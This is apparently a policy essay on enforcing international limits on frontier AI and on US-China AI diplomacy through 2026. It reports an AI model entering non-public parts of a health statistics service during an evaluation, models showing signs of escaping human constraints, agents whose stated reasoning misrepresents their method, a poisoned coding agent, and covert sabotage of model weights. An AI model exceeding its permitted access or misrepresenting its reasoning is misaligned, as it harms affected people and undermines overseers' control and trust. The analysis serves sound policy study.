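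The easiest thing to verify is that a chip is switched off. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require chips to be switched off wherever inspectors could not tell how they were being used. An inspector would need little more than a meter and a seal, and would learn no secrets. But the owner would lose any income from the chips. Until better checks exist, governments would have to either trust each other about how chips are used or leave very expensive machines idle.

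## What can be done when a state cheats, leaves or never joins?

An inspector who finds a hidden data centre can only report it. Other governments then have to respond, and Iklé's warning about trivial consequences applies to AI as much as to missiles. The responses in proposed AI treaties range from a public accusation to an air strike.

### From publicity to force

The mildest response is publicity, and the Council of Europe's AI convention provides for nothing stronger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers under a compute limit would also have little more than publicity to use against one another. If they had no way to halt one another's training, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep trading with the others, and a country with far more advanced AI might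 not need that trade.

A state that cheats could also lose benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition attract members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which it could later withdraw. Their draft and O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would also limit chip sales to outsiders. Such trade measures go further but work slowly, because a country keeps the chips it already has.

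Chip cut-offs would take effect immediately. Scher and colleagues describe several but left them out of their draft. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's large groups of chips, or several governments could jointly control the licences that chips need to keep working. Countries could also put their data centres in a third country, which could seize them.

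*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a speculative alternative in which a government builds the penalty into its own AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, which would degrade automatically if there were credible evidence that the government had broken its commitment. The government might secretly train a new AI without the mechanism, so evidence of that would also have to trigger the penalty.

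Other states can impose sanctions, such as asset freezes and visa bans. Under Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council can then demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Sanctions can also fail against a determined state. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions since 2006.

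The most severe responses are sabotage and military force. Article XII of the draft permits both. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rival states will use them even without a treaty.

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a government gains nothing and loses nothing by complying. If it cheats, it gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if somebody does. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating is worth on average:

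(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

A state can expect to lose by cheating when the chance of detection, *p*, is greater than *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*), where *g* is the gain if it goes undetected and *L* is the loss if it is caught. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 40) = 5. At 30 per cent, it is (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = −5.

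| Gain if undetected | Loss if caught | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

If the only penalty is embarrassment, as in the third row, inspectors have to catch nearly every cheat. The fourth row shows a decisive gain, such as a lasting military advantage over every rival. Other states could in theory restore the 20 per cent threshold with a penalty a hundred times larger, as in the last row, but a state that had gained such an advantage could stop anyone from punishing it. Detection would therefore deter cheating only if it came early enough for others to act before the project succeeded.

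The calculation also depends on compliance being safe. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may fear that it will lose everything if it complies, and may then cheat even if cheating is unlikely to succeed.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that strong enforcement may be unnecessary, because an arms race would endanger everyone in it and leaders who understood this would not want to start one. This depends on how likely leaders think a disaster is. Suppose a leader values success at 1,000 and a disaster, such as war or loss of control, at −10,000. If he thinks a disaster has a 10 per cent chance, racing is worth 900 − 1,000 = −100, so he needs no deterring. If his engineers persuade him that the chance is 5 per cent, racing is worth 950 − 500 = 450, and enforcement would be needed to deter him.

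### Article XII

Building superintelligence may bring a gain so decisive that no later penalty could match it, so Article XII lets parties stop the project itself. Any party may act alone if it has credible evidence that a state or private group is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then hack the project, seize its chips or bomb them.

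The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not become a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these requirements.

Most arms treaties leave such threats implicit. Scher and colleagues think stating them strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made the same demand more bluntly in *TIME*, telling governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *The Manhattan Trap* quotes this passage.

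The article's limits are weaker than they look. The draft's presumption about unapproved training runs could make even an oversized translation model grounds for action. Proportionality ought to rule out bombing over one such model, but the attacker is the first to judge what is proportionate. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the United States and China can each veto its decision. The limits would therefore restrain smaller countries more than these two powers, which are the best able to attack.

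### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would spy on the project and quietly sabotage its training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. A government that expected this response would not make the bid.

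The covert forms of sabotage in the deterrence strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) include bribing or blackmailing insiders to tamper with training data or model weights. MAIM would thus depend on the kind of corruption that other proposed laws are meant to prevent, and a company that secured its models well would weaken the deterrent.

The main difference from Article XII is that MAIM has no agreed limit. A developer can look up how much training the draft treaty allows, and inspectors can confirm that it has complied, but under MAIM a project is at risk whenever any rival finds it unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage because it requires no long negotiations, and they expect states to break any treaty that has no force behind it. But they also want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and to allow inspections so that nobody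 attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. With those additions, MAIM would need much of what a treaty requires.

"Superintelligence Strategy" said in March 2025 that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, already existed. American and Chinese developers have kept training more capable models since then. Perhaps neither government yet regards those models as a bid for dominance, but the threat of sabotage has not visibly slowed anyone.

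### Would an attack be legal?

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence could arrive so fast that states would have to act first.

Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack, and the people running it may not intend one. Israel defended its 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor with a similar argument for striking first, saying that Iraq would use the reactor to make atomic bombs. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

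A treaty could not create a new exception, because the Charter prevails over any agreement that conflicts with it. Members might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count if the government objected at the time of the strike. Countries that never joined the treaty would not have given this consent.

Supporters can reply that waiting for an armed attack makes no sense if the first one would be final. They would have to persuade other governments that a state may act in self-defence when it has its last chance to stop a project. The Security Council could also authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto that. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. These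 cases show that states do attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it.

### Could an attack start a war?

A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, or how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict. If the data centre also ran air-defence software, the state might mistake the strike for the start of an invasion.

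*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that full protection is impractical. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would still face threats from hackers and disloyal staff. They also advise building large data centres far from cities to limit casualties from any strike.

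Published rules like those in Article XII could reduce misunderstandings, because the target would know why it was under attack and how to make the attack stop. The rules would help less if the accusation were false.

Attackers would also have little time, because copies of a finished model are hard to trace. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, so bombing the data centre after training might not eliminate the model. This would push governments to strike early, when the evidence is weakest.

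### Ending the treaty, or leaving it

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of them defines what would count as success and end the treaty. Most of their exit rules deal with members that want to leave early. An AI treaty would probably need rules for ending in success as well as for early exit, because most supporters of limits hope to lift them one day.

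Members might disagree about when that day had come, since one could have joined out of fear of losing control and another out of fear of unemployment. Companies would also work to pass whatever test the treaty set. Finke describes an AI system that paid testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. None of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days when its developers opened the challenge to the public. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

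| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, then a two-year extension or an end if members cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the limits | Unlimited |
| Who proposes when to relax the limits | A new organisation, subject to the members' agreement | The council |
| Notice to leave | Four months | Twelve months |
| Chips of a state that leaves | No special rule | The state must surrender or disable its large groups of chips |

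Finke chose four months' notice because that is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken, so a member that saw an outsider start building one could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically build leading AI, Finke would allow no withdrawal at all. This notice period protects the member that leaves. The rules of Scher and colleagues instead protect everyone else, since a departing state that still had its chips could begin a banned training run on the day its notice expired. But a state that leaves because it feels threatened is unlikely to hand over its chips first, and the others would then have to resort to sanctions or force again.

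### Countries and groups outside the agreement

According to MIRI, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders, so the United States and China would probably do most of the policing. Scher and colleagues expect the two to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country.

Barnett thinks the coalition might manage a few holdouts through diplomacy, economic pressure or threats. But if the holdouts had enough untracked chips, the limits could become unworkable. Governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips, and researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate. Barnett considers weak enforcement reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. That is a reason to keep chips from spreading now, even if governments have not agreed on penalties.

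Deterrence also requires an opponent with something to lose. A terrorist group has no economy to sanction and perhaps no data centre to bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore deny such groups dangerous AI capabilities by tracking chips, guarding model weights and making AI companies screen for dangerous requests. Governments would have to prosecute private developers on their own territory. If the gang in the hospital case moved its stolen model to a country outside the treaty, Article XII would not apply because the gang is not trying to build superintelligence, and the hospitals would depend on ordinary police cooperation.

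### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

States may increasingly act through AI agents, which could break a treaty on their own initiative or on secret orders. An official who orders a banned cyberattack today runs the risk that a subordinate will refuse or tell a journalist, but an AI agent built to obey only its government might do neither. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty.

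Suppose two countries agree not to attack each other's power grids, and a general tells an AI agent to shut down a substation across the border. Before acting, the agent would find the relevant clause, compare possible readings of it and consult the rulings of any tribunal the treaty had set up. If the risk of a breach were too high, it would refuse. According to the article, present agents are too unreliable for this, but better ones should arrive soon. In one experiment, AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a 2025 international law competition received average to superior scores.

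An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned AI models about customary international law, the models could describe the correct method but had not used it. A state could also publish large numbers of false accounts online of how countries interpret the treaty, hoping that agents would learn from them.

Checking the agents is the harder problem. Each government would want proof that its rival had deployed the approved agent and not a look-alike secretly loyal to that rival. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests comparing the weights of deployed models with those of the approved version, or connecting every agent to a certified server that randomly audits its legal judgements. Either check would cover only the agents that a state admitted to running. If the approved agent refused an order that broke the treaty,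 a government could give the same order to another agent in a hidden data centre, so inspectors would still have to find the chips there.

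## How far have the United States and China agreed?

Most proposals for limiting advanced AI depend on the United States and China. The leading developers work in those two countries, and either government could veto a UN Security Council decision to enforce a limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by both would gain much more time than an American pause alone. So far the two governments have agreed on a dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a statement about nuclear weapons, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

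### The nuclear statement of 2024

President Biden met President Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same phrase in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), so the two governments agree on what the leaders accepted. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

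The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI warning system wrongly reports forty missiles heading for Beijing, and Xi has ten minutes to respond. He would still make the decision, but the false warning would leave him little choice. American policy has gone further since 2022 by requiring human involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. To agree on the same rule, the two countries would have had to discuss how they detect attacks, which both keep secret.

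The statement also includes no way to verify compliance. Neither government gave up much by making it, because neither seems to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

At the same meeting, the leaders argued about matters that any larger agreement would have to settle. Biden complained of Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, and Xi replied that there was no evidence for the claim. A promise not to use AI for such attacks would be hard to enforce because the two governments cannot agree on who carried out past attacks. Xi also objected to the "small yard, high fences" policy, under which the United States tightly controls exports of a few important technologies, including AI chips.

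### A slowdown rejected, a dialogue accepted

The talks continued under President Trump, and the two delegations discussed "guardrails" for AI during his visit to Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Both governments have reason to want this, since a gang with a stolen model could attack hospitals in either country.

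In September the heads of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown, in which American and Chinese developers would slow down together so that none fell behind by being careful. Both governments rejected it. On 20 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, a much smaller step than a slowdown. They did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

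Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a session in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese version uses "AI".

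The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese list does not contain it. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name is no evidence that the two governments have begun to negotiate over the far more capable systems that the draft treaties would ban.

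China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went beyond the published list when he briefed reporters. He said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He did not explain what either country would have to do.

### When would either side use the channel?

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the new channel, which incidents would require a warning or what should happen afterwards. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake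 the other's technical accident for an attack.

A recent accident shows how hard the criteria would be to write. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, a prompt American warning could have kept Beijing from treating the intrusion as espionage. But Washington might have considered the incident too minor to report, or been unwilling to admit that an American company had lost control of its model.

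China would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway model, and the victim would probably ask for the company's records to verify the claim. The channel is therefore better suited to accidents and criminal attacks than to deliberate corruption. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case, Chinese intelligence would have no reason to warn the Americans that it had poisoned their coding agent.

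A government also can't pass on information it doesn't have. China's four-hour reporting rule for serious incidents would help Beijing learn of them quickly, but California's 15-day deadline is slow, and the reports go to a state office rather than the federal government. Unless Congress passes a faster federal rule, Washington may often have to rely on companies to volunteer the information.

A communication channel doesn't work if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries also agreed in Washington to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which might help prevent such refusals. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a think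 tank in Beijing, who saw such working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents.

### Shenzhen

According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Americans expected the dialogue to set up the direct channel for incidents. They also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's published list had mentioned the channel but not testing or human judgement. By 17 November neither government had announced a date for that month's session.

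Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules for AI but spoke of "joint guardrails" with China, which is consistent if he meant an arrangement between the two countries only. China wants a wider arrangement. In September a journalist asked its foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

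The most important result from Shenzhen is known mainly from a television interview. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later said that no major operation should start without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his account. China's record of the meeting is brief, so outsiders cannot compare two full texts as they could after Lima.

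One of Bessent's versions requires people to take part in any military decision, which would bar a drone from choosing and destroying a truck by itself. The other covers only major operations and would probably allow that drone. The narrower version fits American policy better, since three weeks earlier the United States had voted against a UN resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons.

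"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the nuclear statement. Suppose an AI system plans 400 air strikes for the first night of a war, and a general approves the whole list after reading it for five minutes. He would be involved, but he could not have checked the targets.

| Date | Understanding | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching texts from both governments |
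| May 2026 | Protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups | Press report of Bessent's remarks |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Nearly identical texts from both governments |
| September 2026 | Joint prevention of misuse | Wang Yi's briefing to reporters |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview |

None of these understandings appears to be legally binding, since wording such as "affirm" and "exchange views" suggests that neither government meant to create legal duties.

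The Commerce Department issued its new restrictions on chips in overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. The timing suggests that Washington sees no conflict between talking to China about AI safety and limiting China's AI industry.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies at Trump's golf club in Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expected them to discuss trade, namely tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of their tariff truce.

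### Why neither government wants to slow down

Bessent said in May that keeping America's lead over China in AI was "of utmost importance", and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of that lead. In November he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Someone who believes this has no reason to accept a slowdown, which would weaken both America's defence and its bargaining position. The argument is less convincing for the risk of losing control of AI, since a lead does not protect Americans from a model that an American company cannot stop.

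Chinese officials suspect that a slowdown would lock in the American lead. When Wang Yi explained what China meant by a fair relationship with the United States, he included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". The suspicion is reasonable for some kinds of slowdown. If the best Chinese developer is six months behind the best American one and both countries halve their pace, the difference in ability stays the same, but the Chinese developer needs a year instead of six months to reach the level the American one has today.

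A fixed ceiling would have the opposite effect. If the American developer stopped at today's level and the Chinese developer could continue until it reached the same level, the American lead would disappear in six months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets this kind of ceiling on training. So the companies' proposal and the draft treaty favour different countries, although both are called a "slowdown".

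The United States would keep some advantage under a ceiling because it has more and better chips for running models. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A ceiling might be easier to negotiate than an equal slowdown, since China's models could catch up in ability while the United States could still run more copies of its own. But each government would need to know that the other had stopped at the ceiling, and inspectors cannot yet reliably check what chips are computing.

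Some influential people in China worry about losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

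The essay is evidence against the common American argument that China would never take such a danger seriously. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits, because a journal article does not bind the government and China had rejected a slowdown two months earlier. A government can fear a technology but fear a rival getting it first even more, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

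### Which agreements are within reach?

Analysts mostly expect small steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes. For example, the two governments could compare methods for testing whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen, without sharing the model or the most dangerous test questions. They could also warn each other about criminal groups that use stolen or modified models. If the gang in the hospital case had stored the weights on a server in China, an American warning might lead Chinese police to it.

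These steps are plausible because they do not restrict competition between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the countries to keep competing while they work together on shared risks. For the same reason, the steps would do little about a company that trains a model it cannot control, beyond giving the other country some warning.

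A duty to report incidents looks like the best candidate for a binding agreement. A useful precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It required each side to notify the other immediately if an accidental or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. The two countries were able to agree on when to notify each other without limiting any missiles.

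An AI version might require a government to give notice within six hours of learning that a model developed on its territory had entered computers in the other country without permission. The parties would have to define "model" and "permission", name the offices that send and receive warnings, and promise not to exploit a flaw that a warning revealed. They would also need national laws requiring companies to report quickly enough. Inspectors would be less important than in an arms treaty, because the victim would often discover the intrusion on its own and would know whether it had been warned.

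The US president could probably make such an agreement on his own authority, as Nixon did in 1971. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote.

A binding limit on training would require far more agreement. The two governments would have to settle on a ceiling, a way of lowering it, access for inspectors and a response to cheating, and then bring in other countries before those countries caught up. They would also have to discuss chips, which the United States has so far kept out of the talks on AI risk. China is unlikely to let American inspectors count its chips while the United States is trying to reduce their number.
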